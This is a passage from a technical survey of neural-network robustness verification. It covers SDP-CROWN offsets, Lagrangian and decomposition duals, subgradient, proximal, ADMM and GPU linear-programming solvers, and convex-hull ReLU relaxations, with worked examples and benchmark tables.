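SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that bound propagation chooses but replaces the offset with one that only has to hold on a ball. Suppose the pre-activations z of a layer lie within Euclidean distance ρ of a point p. As in the backward pass, let ν̂ hold the coefficients of the ReLU outputs and ν those of the pre-activations. After the change from lower to upper bounds, the paper's Theorem 4.1 states that for every κ > 0 and every ν,

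ν̂ᵀmax(0, z) ≤ νᵀz + H(κ) for all z in the ball, where

H(κ) = ½[κ(ρ² − ‖p‖₂²) + ‖ψ‖₂²/κ]

ψᵢ = max(ν̂ᵢ − νᵢ + κpᵢ, νᵢ − κpᵢ, 0).

The number κ is the only new parameter for the layer. (The paper calls it λ, a letter that here already stands for the multipliers of the ReLU equations.)

Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from a semidefinite relaxation, but it also follows from Lagrangian relaxation of the ball's single constraint. Inside the ball, ρ² − ‖z − p‖₂² is nonnegative, so adding κ/2 times this quantity can only increase the objective:

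ν̂ᵀmax(0, z) − νᵀz ≤ ν̂ᵀmax(0, z) − νᵀz + (κ/2)(ρ² − ‖z − p‖₂²).

Expanding the square splits the right-hand side into a constant, (κ/2)(ρ² − ‖p‖₂²), and a separate function of each zᵢ. For zᵢ ≥ 0 that function is

(ν̂ᵢ − νᵢ + κpᵢ)zᵢ − κzᵢ²/2,

whose maximum is max(0, ν̂ᵢ − νᵢ + κpᵢ)²/(2κ). For zᵢ ≤ 0 the same calculation gives max(0, νᵢ − κpᵢ)²/(2κ). The larger of the two is ψᵢ²/(2κ), and adding these terms to the constant gives H(κ).

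When the ball is centred at 0, ψ does not depend on κ, so the best choice is κ = ‖ψ‖₂/ρ and the offset becomes ρ‖ψ‖₂. Bound propagation on the enclosing box uses the slope νᵢ = ν̂ᵢ/2 wherever ν̂ᵢ is positive, and its offset is ρ times the sum of the positive νᵢ. With the same slopes, the new offset is ρ times the square root of the sum of the squares of the positive νᵢ. The box offset is at most √n times the new one, with equality when all the νᵢ are equal and positive. (One passage of the paper mistakenly has "at least" √n.) Chiu and colleagues also prove that, for a ball centred at 0, no smaller offset is valid with the same slopes.

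In the sum of 100 ReLUs, the offset falls from 50 to 5 and the bound from 55 to 10, the true maximum. In the running example on the disc, the pre-activations fill a disc of radius √2 centred at 0, and both entries of ψ are 1/2. The offset is therefore √2 · √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1, so

y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2,

which is exact.

When the range of z lies away from 0, the new offset can be worse than the old one. For example, a single unit with z between 1 and 3 has p = 2 and ρ = 1. This unit is always on, so ordinary bound propagation with slope 1 needs no offset. For ν̂ = ν = 1, however, the smallest value of H is 1/8, at κ = 1/4. Both offsets are valid for the same slopes, so a verifier can keep the smaller. Chiu and colleagues also give an extension that combines the two descriptions by adding a multiplier per unit for the upper edge of the triangle.

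### Finding the balls, and the experiments

To apply the formula in every layer, the verifier needs a ball around each layer's pre-activations. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. If the inputs lie within ε of m, the pre-activations in layer k therefore lie within

‖W⁽ᵏ⁾‖₂ · … · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂ · ε

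of the values that the network computes at m. (The paper's formula for the centre multiplies m by the weight matrices but leaves out the ReLUs between them, which is wrong whenever a ReLU is off at m.) The program then adjusts the slopes α and the new parameters κ together by gradient steps.

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that no permitted change alters the label. The largest network, ConvLarge for CIFAR-10, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. For an ℓ2 ball of radius 8/255, the results were:

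| Method | Verified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 s |
| BICCOS | 6.0% | 282 s |
| Lipschitz bound | 47.5% | 1.2 s once for the network |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |

β-CROWN adds case splitting to α-CROWN, and BICCOS adds further linear constraints to that. Attacks showed that no method could verify more than 72.5%.

The Lipschitz bound multiplies the spectral norms of the layers to bound how fast a score difference can change, then multiplies the result by the radius. It does not relax individual ReLUs. This crude calculation still verified 47.5% of the images, which shows how much the other three methods lost by enclosing balls in boxes.

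The networks also suited methods based on balls. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all of them with a penalty on the spectral norms to keep the Lipschitz bound small. Without such training, the product of spectral norms can be so large that the balls give little information. After retraining, ConvLarge classified 74% of unmodified images correctly. On a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, a full semidefinite relaxation was tighter than SDP-CROWN. It verified 53% of the images, close to the 54% upper limit set by attacks, while SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%. The full relaxation took about 0.3 hours per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN, and was too slow for the other networks.

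A year later, the same group addressed the dependence on special training in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which traces part of the problem to the shape of the enclosing sets. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) maps the unit disc to an ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc around this ellipse is about 2.6 times as wide as the ellipse in its narrow direction, and an ellipse with axes parallel to the coordinate axes cannot match its tilt.

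The 2026 method instead keeps the description z = Wx + b with x in a ball or ellipsoid, which is exact in the first layer. It optimises the slopes directly rather than taking them from α-CROWN. The quadratic terms couple the units through W, so the bound involves the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Computing the best bound would require solving a large semidefinite program, so the method replaces the eigenvalue with an upper limit computed from the matrix's row sums. The resulting bound is still sound but may be looser.

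On ConvLarge, the share of images verified rose only slightly, from 63.5% to 66.5%, or to 70.5% with case splitting. The gain was much larger on CNN-A-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network trained without control of its spectral norms. At a radius of 32/255, the 2025 method verified 9% of the images and β-CROWN verified 12.5%. The new method verified 39.5%, or 49% with case splitting. Attacks showed that at most 63.5% could be verified.

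## Algorithms for minimising the dual

Once the input set and the hidden-unit bounds are fixed, the best dual bound is the minimum of a convex function of the multipliers. One backward pass gives a quick bound that is often loose, while solving a linear program exactly gives the best bound but can take very long. Most of the algorithms below fall between these two in speed and tightness. Each of their steps takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network, and more steps usually give a tighter bound.

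### Why general-purpose solvers are slow

A commercial solver such as Gurobi can solve the linear program of the triangle relaxation directly. General-purpose solvers mostly use either the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, or an interior-point (barrier) method, which moves through its interior. Both repeatedly factorise matrices to solve large sparse linear systems. GPUs do not easily accelerate this kind of algebra, as *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains, so classical solvers usually run on CPUs.

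General-purpose solvers also make no use of the network's structure. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image, but standard solvers often treat it as a general matrix, as Bunel and colleagues point out. As recently as 2025, Chiu and colleagues left exact linear-programming bounds out of their tests on two CIFAR-10 networks because of the computation required.

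Stopping a solver early may leave no valid bound. The ordinary (primal) simplex method moves through feasible points of the linear program, and the value at such a point can lie below the true maximum. In the running example, the input (−1, 0) gives both units a pre-activation of −1, where the triangles allow outputs of 1/2 each and therefore y = 1. If the solver stopped there, a verifier that took 1 as an upper bound would wrongly conclude that y never exceeds 1.5, although y reaches 2.

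The dual simplex method avoids this error because its multipliers are admissible at every step, so each step gives a valid bound. However, its steps are slow. When Bunel and colleagues stopped Gurobi at the first dual simplex step after a time limit, the bounds became much worse without a comparable saving in time.

### The subgradient method

Dvijotham and colleagues minimised the Lagrangian dual D(μ, λ) with a subgradient method, which repeats three operations:

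1. Solve the small problems for the current multipliers. This gives an input x⁽⁰⁾, an output for each ReLU, and a pre-activation for each hidden unit.
2. Measure how far these values violate the layer equations. The residual for μ⁽ᵏ⁾ is z⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾, and the residual for λ⁽ᵏ⁾ is x⁽ᵏ⁾ − max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾).
3. Subtract s times each residual from the corresponding multiplier, where s > 0 is the step size.

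If a pre-activation is larger than the previous layer's values imply, its residual is positive. The step then lowers its multiplier, so large values of z add less to the objective in the next round. For fixed values of the network's variables, the relaxed objective is a linear function of the multipliers, and its slopes are the residuals. D is never below this function and equals it at the current multipliers, so the residuals form a subgradient, which generalises the gradient to convex functions with kinks.

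In the running example, the bound on y at the starting point μ = (0, 0) is 4. The optimal z is 2 for both units, and every input is equally good. If the program picks the input (0, 0), both residuals are 2, and a step of size 1/4 moves the multipliers to (−1/2, −1/2), which gives the best possible bound, 3. If it picks (1, 1) instead, the residuals are 0 and 2, and a step of the same size moves the multipliers to (0, −1/2), where the bound is still 4.

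A subgradient step can make the bound worse. At (−1/2, −1/2), z = −2 and z = 2 are both optimal for each unit. If the algorithm picks z = 2 for both units and the input (1, 0), the residuals are 1 and 1, and another step of size 1/4 moves to (−3/4, −3/4), where the bound is 4.5. A program should therefore reduce the step size over time. If the step sizes tend to zero but their sum is infinite, the best bound found so far converges to the minimum of D.

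Software for training neural networks can compute the residuals by automatic differentiation, because evaluating D involves only matrix products, maxima and sums. Tao, Tong and Tan (2026), in *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, implement several dual methods this way in PyTorch, and one of their case studies is verifying the requirement cᵀf(x) + d ≤ 0. They also derive backpropagation from a Lagrangian by treating each intermediate value as a separate variable with its own equation. Setting the Lagrangian's derivatives with respect to these variables to zero gives the multipliers one after another, starting at the output.

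When some constraints are inequalities, the method must also keep their multipliers nonnegative. The 2026 verifier by Shmuel and Katz has a multiplier γ ≥ 0 for each of its joint constraints. Every nonnegative γ gives a valid bound, so a program only has to replace negative entries of γ with zero after each step.

### Lagrangian decomposition

The Lagrangian dual has two multipliers for most hidden units, one for the affine equation and one for the ReLU. Bunel and colleagues found a dual that needs only one. They start from the triangle relaxation and give each pre-activation vector two copies. The previous layer's affine map produces the copy z_A⁽ᵏ⁾, and the copy z_B⁽ᵏ⁾ enters the ReLU. Requiring z_A⁽ᵏ⁾ = z_B⁽ᵏ⁾ for every hidden layer recovers the original linear program. Relaxing these equations with multipliers ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ gives the objective

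gᵀx⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + d′ + Σₖ ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ(z_B⁽ᵏ⁾ − z_A⁽ᵏ⁾).

The problem now splits into blocks. The first contains the input and z_A⁽¹⁾. Each later block contains z_B⁽ᵏ⁾, the ReLU outputs x⁽ᵏ⁾ and the next layer's copy z_A⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾x⁽ᵏ⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, except the last, which ends with x⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. Unlike the Lagrangian dual, this arrangement keeps each ReLU's input and output in the same block.

Within a block, substituting for z_A⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ leaves a separate problem for each hidden unit. Write

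θ⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᵀρ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ for k = 1, …, L − 2, and θ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = −g.

Each unit then maximises ρz − θt over its triangle, where t is its output. The answer is R(ρ, θ), the same function as in the Lagrangian dual. Adding the blocks gives the decomposition dual,

q(ρ) = h_X(−W⁽¹⁾ᵀρ⁽¹⁾) + Σ R(ρ, θ) − Σₖ ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀb⁽ᵏ⁾ + d′.

By weak duality, v* ≤ q(ρ) for every ρ. To minimise q, the subgradient method solves the blocks at each iteration k and subtracts s(z_B⁽ᵏ⁾ − z_A⁽ᵏ⁾) from ρ⁽ᵏ⁾. Computing θ requires the same operations as backpropagation, and computing the copies z_A requires the same operations as a forward pass, so the method can use existing GPU code for both.

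Theorem 1 of Bunel and colleagues compares the two duals. Restated for upper bounds, it says that

q(μ) ≤ D(μ, λ) for all μ and λ.

The proof takes one unit at a time. For any z in the unit's interval,

μz − θ·max(0, z) = [μz − λ·max(0, z)] + (λ − θ)·max(0, z).

The bracket is at most R(μ, λ). The last term is at most the unit's contribution to B⁽ᵏ⁾, which is the maximum of (λ − θ)x over all outputs x in the unit's interval. So R(μ, θ) is at most the sum of these two terms of D. In the last hidden layer λ and θ are equal, and all remaining terms of q and D agree, so summing this inequality over the units proves the theorem.

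If λ = θ, the terms B⁽ᵏ⁾ vanish and D(μ, λ) = q(μ). So q(μ) is the lowest value that D can reach for a given μ, and the two duals have the same minimum. De Palma and colleagues describe the decomposition geometrically as a search over a smaller part of the Lagrangian dual's space that always contains an optimum. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, this reduces the number of multipliers from 300 to 200.

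The two duals are the same function for the running example, because it has one hidden layer and therefore no λ. They differ for the two-layer version with output max(0, y − 1). Its best multipliers were −3/4 for the new unit, −3/8 for each first-layer μ and −3/4 for each λ, with a bound of 2.25. If a search stops at these values of μ but with λ = −1/2, the Lagrangian dual gives 3.25, which is worse than the bound of 3 from zero multipliers. The decomposition dual gives 2.25 with the same μ.

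The theorem also provides a good starting point for minimising the dual. In Wong and Kolter's backward pass, μ = −ν and λ = −ν̂, and the recursion ν̂⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᵀν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ is the condition λ = θ with the signs changed. Setting ρ = −ν therefore reproduces their bound. A search that starts from this ρ and keeps its best result returns a bound at least as tight as theirs.

### The proximal solver

Bunel and colleagues' second solver avoids choosing the size of each step by trial and error. Given the current multipliers ρ, it looks for new multipliers ρ′ that minimise

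q(ρ′) + (η/2)‖ρ′ − ρ‖₂².

The second term penalises large moves, and the constant η > 0 controls how strongly. Such a proximal step never increases the dual bound if computed exactly. A subgradient step could overshoot at the best multipliers of the running example, but the exact proximal step leaves them unchanged.

The same step has a description in terms of the copies. First maximise the decomposition objective minus a penalty for disagreement,

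gᵀx⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + d′ + Σₖ ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ(z_B⁽ᵏ⁾ − z_A⁽ᵏ⁾) − (1/2η) Σₖ ‖z_B⁽ᵏ⁾ − z_A⁽ᵏ⁾‖₂²,

then subtract (z_B⁽ᵏ⁾ − z_A⁽ᵏ⁾)/η from each ρ⁽ᵏ⁾. This objective is known as an augmented Lagrangian. Its squared terms link the blocks, so the maximisation no longer has a closed-form solution.

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm approximately solves this maximisation problem. At each step, it replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point, maximises that approximation over the feasible set, and moves part of the way towards the maximiser. The linear approximation has the same form as the objective of the decomposition dual, with ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ − (z_B⁽ᵏ⁾ − z_A⁽ᵏ⁾)/η in place of ρ⁽ᵏ⁾, so the program can reuse its code for the small problems. The objective is quadratic along the line to the maximiser, so a formula gives the best step size. Each new point is feasible because it is a weighted average of feasible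 points.

For the running example, take η = 2 and ρ = (0, 0). The small problems allow the input (0, 0), so both z_A copies are 0, and both z_B copies and both ReLU outputs are 2. The copies disagree by 2 in each unit, so the coefficients in the linear approximation are −2/2 = −1. With −1 as the multipliers, the small problems give the input (1, 0), z_A copies of 1, z_B copies of −2 and outputs of 0. After moving a fraction γ of the way there, the outputs add up to 4 − 4γ and the copies disagree by 2 − 5γ in each unit. The objective is

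4 − 4γ − (2 − 5γ)²/2,

which is largest at γ = 0.24. The remaining disagreement is 0.8, so the new multipliers are −0.8/2 = −0.4 each, and q gives a bound of 3.2 on y. One inner step has covered most of the distance from 4 to 3. An exact inner solution would have given multipliers of −1/2 and a bound of 3.

In practice, Bunel and colleagues took at most two inner passes over the network per multiplier update. They updated one layer at a time and, in some experiments, added momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next. Because the inner solution is approximate, its objective value is not a reliable bound, so the program evaluates q at the final multipliers.

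### The CIFAR-10 comparison of 2020

Bunel and colleagues first compared the bounds alone on a small convolutional network, trained on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and tested with changes of up to 12/255. They set the iteration counts so that the three iterative methods took the same average time. Subgradient steps on the decomposition dual gave consistently tighter bounds than those on the Lagrangian dual, and the proximal solver's bounds were tighter still on average. Inserting the final μ from the Lagrangian dual into q, as Theorem 1 allows, tightened most of the Lagrangian bounds, but optimising q from the start was nearly always better.

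The second experiment required a complete proof, for each selected image, that no permitted change could make one chosen wrong label win. All methods except the mixed-integer one used the same branch-and-bound procedure, which splits a problem into cases when the bound is too loose. The base network had 3,172 ReLUs and 1,666 properties to check, the wide network had 6,244 and 300, and the deep network had 6,756 and 250. Each property had a one-hour time limit.

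| Method | Average time, base | Timeouts, base | Timeouts, wide | Timeouts, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, mixed-integer program | 2,036 s | 36.4% | 80.0% | 73.6% |
| Gurobi, linear programs | 1,589 s | 10.6% | 50.7% | 54.0% |
| Lagrangian dual, subgradient | 427 s | 6.5% | 20.0% | 9.6% |
| Decomposition dual, subgradient | 377 s | 5.8% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| Decomposition dual, proximal | 369 s | 5.8% | 18.0% | 6.8% |

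Most of the gain came from replacing Gurobi with any dual method. Even the older dual cut the average time on the base network by a factor of 3.7, and the new dual and proximal solver saved a further 14%. This was partly due to hardware, since Gurobi used one CPU and solved the cases one after another, whereas the dual methods used a GPU and bounded 200 or 300 cases at once.

The results also show that a tighter bound is not always worth the time it takes to compute. Gurobi, using linear programs, solved all 467 of the easiest properties of the base network, with an average of 580 cases and 546 seconds per property. The proximal solver needed an average of 1,378 cases because its bounds were looser, but took only 74 seconds.

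These times are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, De Palma and colleagues combined the decomposition dual with a better way of choosing cases and reported average runtimes up to 50 times shorter than those of earlier complete verifiers. α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the backward pass instead of free multipliers, later became the standard choice in α,β-CROWN.

### Operator splitting

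The proximal solver updates all copies together, so it needs an inner algorithm. *DeepSplit* (2021) instead uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM also penalises squared disagreement between copies, but it divides the variables into two groups. Each round optimises the first group with the second fixed, then the second with the first fixed, and then updates the multipliers.

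With a suitable division, each update has a closed form. For a ReLU, the update finds the point of the triangle nearest to a given pair (z, t). In the running example, the pair (1, 2) lies above the edge t = z/2 + 1, and the nearest point of the triangle is (1.2, 1.6). For an affine layer, the update solves a least-squares problem with the matrix I + WᵀW. This matrix never changes, so a program can factorise it once and reuse the factorisation in every round.

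ADMM's error after N rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the subgradient method. Reducing the guaranteed error by a factor of 10 therefore takes about 10 times as many rounds with ADMM and about 100 times as many with the subgradient method. *DeepSplit* uses ADMM to solve a convex relaxation directly and to high accuracy, instead of replacing it with a weaker one that takes less computation.

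ADMM has a disadvantage when time is short because, until it converges, its copies of the variables differ and the objective value at those copies need not be an upper bound. A verifier can still get a sound bound by evaluating q at the current pre-activation multipliers, since q gives a valid bound for any multiplier values.

### Multipliers from a trained network

Another way to save time is to learn from earlier problems. For a given classifier, the duals for two images differ only in the input set, the hidden-unit bounds and sometimes the specification, so their best multipliers are likely to be related. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham and colleagues train a second network to predict the multipliers while they train the classifier. The loss combines the usual classification loss with a penalty that increases with the dual bound. Gradient steps on this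 loss train the second network to give tighter bounds and the classifier to be more accurate and easier to verify.

The second network had two designs. The direct design predicts each layer's multipliers from that layer's values and the correct label. The backward-forward design is based on the structure of the dual, a sum in which each term involves the multipliers of at most two adjacent layers. Dynamic programming could in principle minimise such a sum by passing information backwards through the layers and then choosing multipliers on a forward pass. The backward-forward design replaces each of these operations with a small trained network. A third version, used as a baseline, sets every multiplier to zero, which reduces the dual to interval arithmetic.

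For these experiments the classifier was trained only on the verification penalty. The table gives upper bounds on the adversarial error rate, obtained directly from the predicted multipliers:

| Multipliers | MNIST, change 0.1 | SVHN, change 0.01 | CIFAR-10, change 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 5.00% | 45.92% | 72.21% |
| Direct design | 4.44% | 42.93% | 70.79% |
| Backward-forward design | 4.72% | 41.52% | 71.36% |

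Predicting the multipliers helped on all three datasets. However, training with zero multipliers on MNIST already gave a lower verified error than Wong and Kolter's 5.82%, so much of the benefit came from training the classifier to suit a simple bound. The predicted multipliers also left room for improvement, since fully verifying the SVHN classifier lowered its bound from 41.52% to 37.56%.

The saving in training time was much larger. The method matched Wong and Kolter's MNIST result in 6 minutes and reached its own best result in 20 minutes, while Wong and Kolter's training took five hours on a slightly slower GPU. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a verified error of 73.33% and an ordinary error of 51.36%. Adversarial training of the same architecture gave an ordinary error of 39.00%, but the verifier could prove nothing about the resulting network.

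### Linear-programming solvers on GPUs

General-purpose solvers have meanwhile moved to GPUs too. Most of the new ones build on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which updates a point and its multipliers together. For the problem of maximising pᵀw over a box subject to Kw = q₀, one version of the step is

w′ = the point of the box nearest to w + s(p + Kᵀλ)

λ′ = λ − s[K(2w′ − w) − q₀].

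An inequality constraint only restricts the sign of its multiplier. At every step, the subgradient method moves to a maximiser of the relaxed objective, while PDHG moves a limited distance towards higher values. *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) states that PDHG converges if both updates use the same step size s and s is at most 1/‖K‖₂.

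The small linear problem from the first section, maximising x₁ + 2x₂ over the square subject to x₁ + x₂ = 0, needs only one step to reach an exact bound. Starting from w = (0, 0) and λ = 0 with s = 1/2, the step gives the point (0.5, 1), which violates the equation and has an objective value of 2.5, far from the true maximum of 1. But the new multiplier is −1.5, and D(−1.5) = |−0.5| + |0.5| = 1, which equals the true maximum. For a ReLU network, the hidden-unit bounds put every variable in a finite interval, so a verifier can likewise turn the multipliers from an unfinished run into a valid bound.

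PDHG needs only matrix–vector products and projections, with no factorisation, but its basic form can take many iterations to reach high accuracy (*Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming*, 2026). The solver PDLP and its GPU versions added practical improvements to PDHG and became competitive with classical solvers (*An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, 2025). In *cuPDLP.jl* (2023), a GPU version matched Gurobi's simplex methods at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ but was slower than Gurobi's barrier method. Verification often needs less accuracy than that, since any bound at or below zero completes the proof.

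*cuPDLPx* (2025) added Halpern iteration with restarts. Halpern iteration averages each new point with the starting point, whose weight shrinks over time, and a restart replaces the starting point with a more recent one. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) proves that the basic algorithm of cuPDLPx is a special case of the one used by HPR-LP, a competing solver. In that paper's tests, HPR-LP had the best overall performance among GPU solvers.

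The newest solver of this family, from *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026), can also certify that a linear program is infeasible, meaning that no point satisfies all its constraints. This is useful after a verifier has split a problem into cases, because an infeasible case contains no input and can be discarded. Lu and Tang tested this on 229 infeasible and 105 unbounded programs derived from MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of optimisation problems. Results on such collections do not show how these solvers would compare with a dual method designed for neural networks, which can apply convolutions directly instead of multiplying by a general matrix.

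Verifiers also need to solve many similar programs at once, as Bunel and colleagues did in 2020. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) applies this approach to general linear programs and solves whole batches on one GPU. *B³-PWL* (2026) uses batches of linear programs to optimise piecewise-linear functions by branch and bound, and credits α,β-CROWN with pioneering branch and bound on GPUs.

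## Tighter linear relaxations and their duals

In the running example, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3 even with the best multipliers, although the true maximum is 2. This gap remains because the relaxation treats each ReLU separately. A tighter bound needs more inequalities, or larger subproblems that each include several units.

### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. They solved exact linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can do better than these programs, so the results show how much the limit weakens verification in practice.

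They compared the results with attacks and with a mixed-integer solver, which represents each ReLU exactly but had a time limit of one hour. The table shows bounds on the adversarial error rate for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

| Training and largest change | Attack (lower limit) | Mixed-integer solver (upper limit) | Exact linear programs | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
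| Adversarial, 0.05 | 6.06% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound, 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |

For the adversarially trained network, perfect optimisation lowered the bound by about 10 percentage points but left it at least 12 points above the true error rate. The barrier mattered much less for the network trained on the bound, where the linear programs came within about one point of the exact answer.

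A second experiment used ten images from each dataset to estimate the largest radius within which no attack can succeed. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius that the linear programs could prove safe was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than that of the smallest successful attack. Some of this difference may come from the attacks, which do not always find the nearest adversarial example.

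### One ReLU and all its inputs

A triangle relates a unit's output to its pre-activation, but does not account for which inputs produced it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Ross Anderson and others, 2018) gives a tighter relaxation, the convex hull of the ReLU together with the affine map before it. The original version uses an auxiliary variable for each unit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) eliminates these variables.

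Consider an unstable unit t = max(0, wᵀx + b) whose inputs x range over a box. These may be the network's inputs or the previous layer's outputs. For each input i, let pᵢ be the end of its interval that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and qᵢ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let z(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at pᵢ and all others are at qᵢ. Now choose a set I and one more input h such that z(I) ≥ 0 but z(I ∪ {h}) < 0. Then

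t ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + z(I)·(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I.

To prove this, we show that the right-hand side is at least 0 and at least the pre-activation. It is nonnegative because every term is. To compare it with the pre-activation, we move every input outside I ∪ {h} to its end qᵢ, which can only increase the pre-activation and leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Both are linear in x_h. They are equal at x_h = q_h, and at x_h = p_h the pre-activation is smaller by −z(I ∪ {h}), so the inequality also holds in between. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with t ≥ 0, t ≥ wᵀx + b and the box, describe the convex hull exactly.

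In the running example, the first unit has z₁ = x₁ + x₂, with pᵢ = −1 and qᵢ = 1. For I = {2} and h = 1, z(I) = 0 and z(I ∪ {h}) = −2, so the inequality is t₁ ≤ x₂ + 1. Exchanging the inputs gives t₁ ≤ x₁ + 1, and the average of the two is the upper edge of the triangle. The second unit has z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which gives t₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ and t₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. Therefore

y = t₁ + t₂ ≤ (x₂ + 1) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

This is the exact maximum, so the bound on v* is −0.5, which proves the specification. The bound depends on the choice of inequalities, since adding the other two gives only y ≤ 2x₁ + 2 ≤ 4.

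The convex hull's improvement over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a ReLU unit adds n inputs, each in [−1, 1], where n is even. If half of the inputs are 1 and the others are −1, the pre-activation is 0, and the triangle allows an output as large as n/2. The convex hull allows only the true output, 0, because this input is a corner of the box and so is not an average of other points in the box.

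A unit with d nonzero weights can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉) inequalities, which is 2 for d = 2, 1,260 for d = 10 and about 5 × 10³⁰ for d = 100. A program cannot list them all when d is large, but it can quickly find the tightest one at a given point. It sorts the inputs by (xᵢ − pᵢ)/(qᵢ − pᵢ) and adds them to I, smallest first, until the next input, h, would make z(I) negative. Sorting takes O(n log n) time, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a linear-time refinement.

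At the triangle relaxation's solution, with input (1, 0) and outputs (1.5, 1.5), the search puts x₂ in I for both units. It returns the inequalities t₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 and t₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. The solution violates both, since each right-hand side equals 1 at x₂ = 0. Adding them to the linear program lowers its optimum from 3 to 2 in one round.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used the search in two verifiers. OptC2V solves the linear program, adds the most violated inequality for every earlier unit, and repeats this for three rounds. FastC2V, which solves no linear programs, runs an ordinary backward pass, reconstructs the hidden values at the resulting worst input, and replaces the upper line of each unit whose output violates one of the new inequalities. It then runs the backward pass again. The table shows how many of the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images were verified, and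 the average time per image.

| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100 | MNIST, 9 × 200 | MNIST, ConvBig | CIFAR-10, ConvSmall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle linear programs | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
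| Upper limit from attacks | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the exact triangle programs on six of the seven networks tested, and in much less time. A well-chosen inequality therefore helped more than solving the weaker triangle relaxation exactly. OptC2V still left hundreds of images undecided on the fully connected networks.

### A dual with exponentially many multipliers

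Moving Anderson's inequalities into the objective gives each one a nonnegative multiplier, so the dual has exponentially many variables. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021), De Palma, Behl and colleagues keep nearly all of these variables at zero.

Their formulation gives each unstable unit a switch σ, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and adds the constraints

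t ≤ uσ and t ≤ z − l(1 − σ).

Together with t ≥ 0 and t ≥ z, these constraints describe the ReLU exactly if σ must be 0 or 1, and the triangle relaxation if σ can be any number between 0 and 1. The variables of the starting dual are the multipliers of these constraints, so its best bound equals that of the triangle relaxation.

The Active Set algorithm then extends this dual step by step:

1. For the current multipliers, maximise the relaxed objective. Each hidden variable has its own interval, so it moves to one end.
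2. At the resulting point, search for the most violated of Anderson's inequalities for each unit and add their multipliers to the active set.
3. Take a subgradient step on the active multipliers and replace negative values by zero.

The bound is valid at every stage, because zero is an admissible value for all the multipliers outside the set. In the running example, two of these multipliers are enough. Setting both to 1 turns the relaxed objective into

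t₁ + t₂ + (x₂ + 1 − t₁) + (1 − x₂ − t₂) = 2,

in which every variable cancels.

The active set takes more memory as it grows. A second algorithm, Saddle Point, uses Frank–Wolfe steps, each of which moves the multipliers towards a corner of their permitted set. The same linear-time search can find this corner. Because a corner has few nonzero multipliers, memory use grows only in proportion to the number of units. However, the algorithm restricts the multipliers to a smaller set, which may exclude the best ones.

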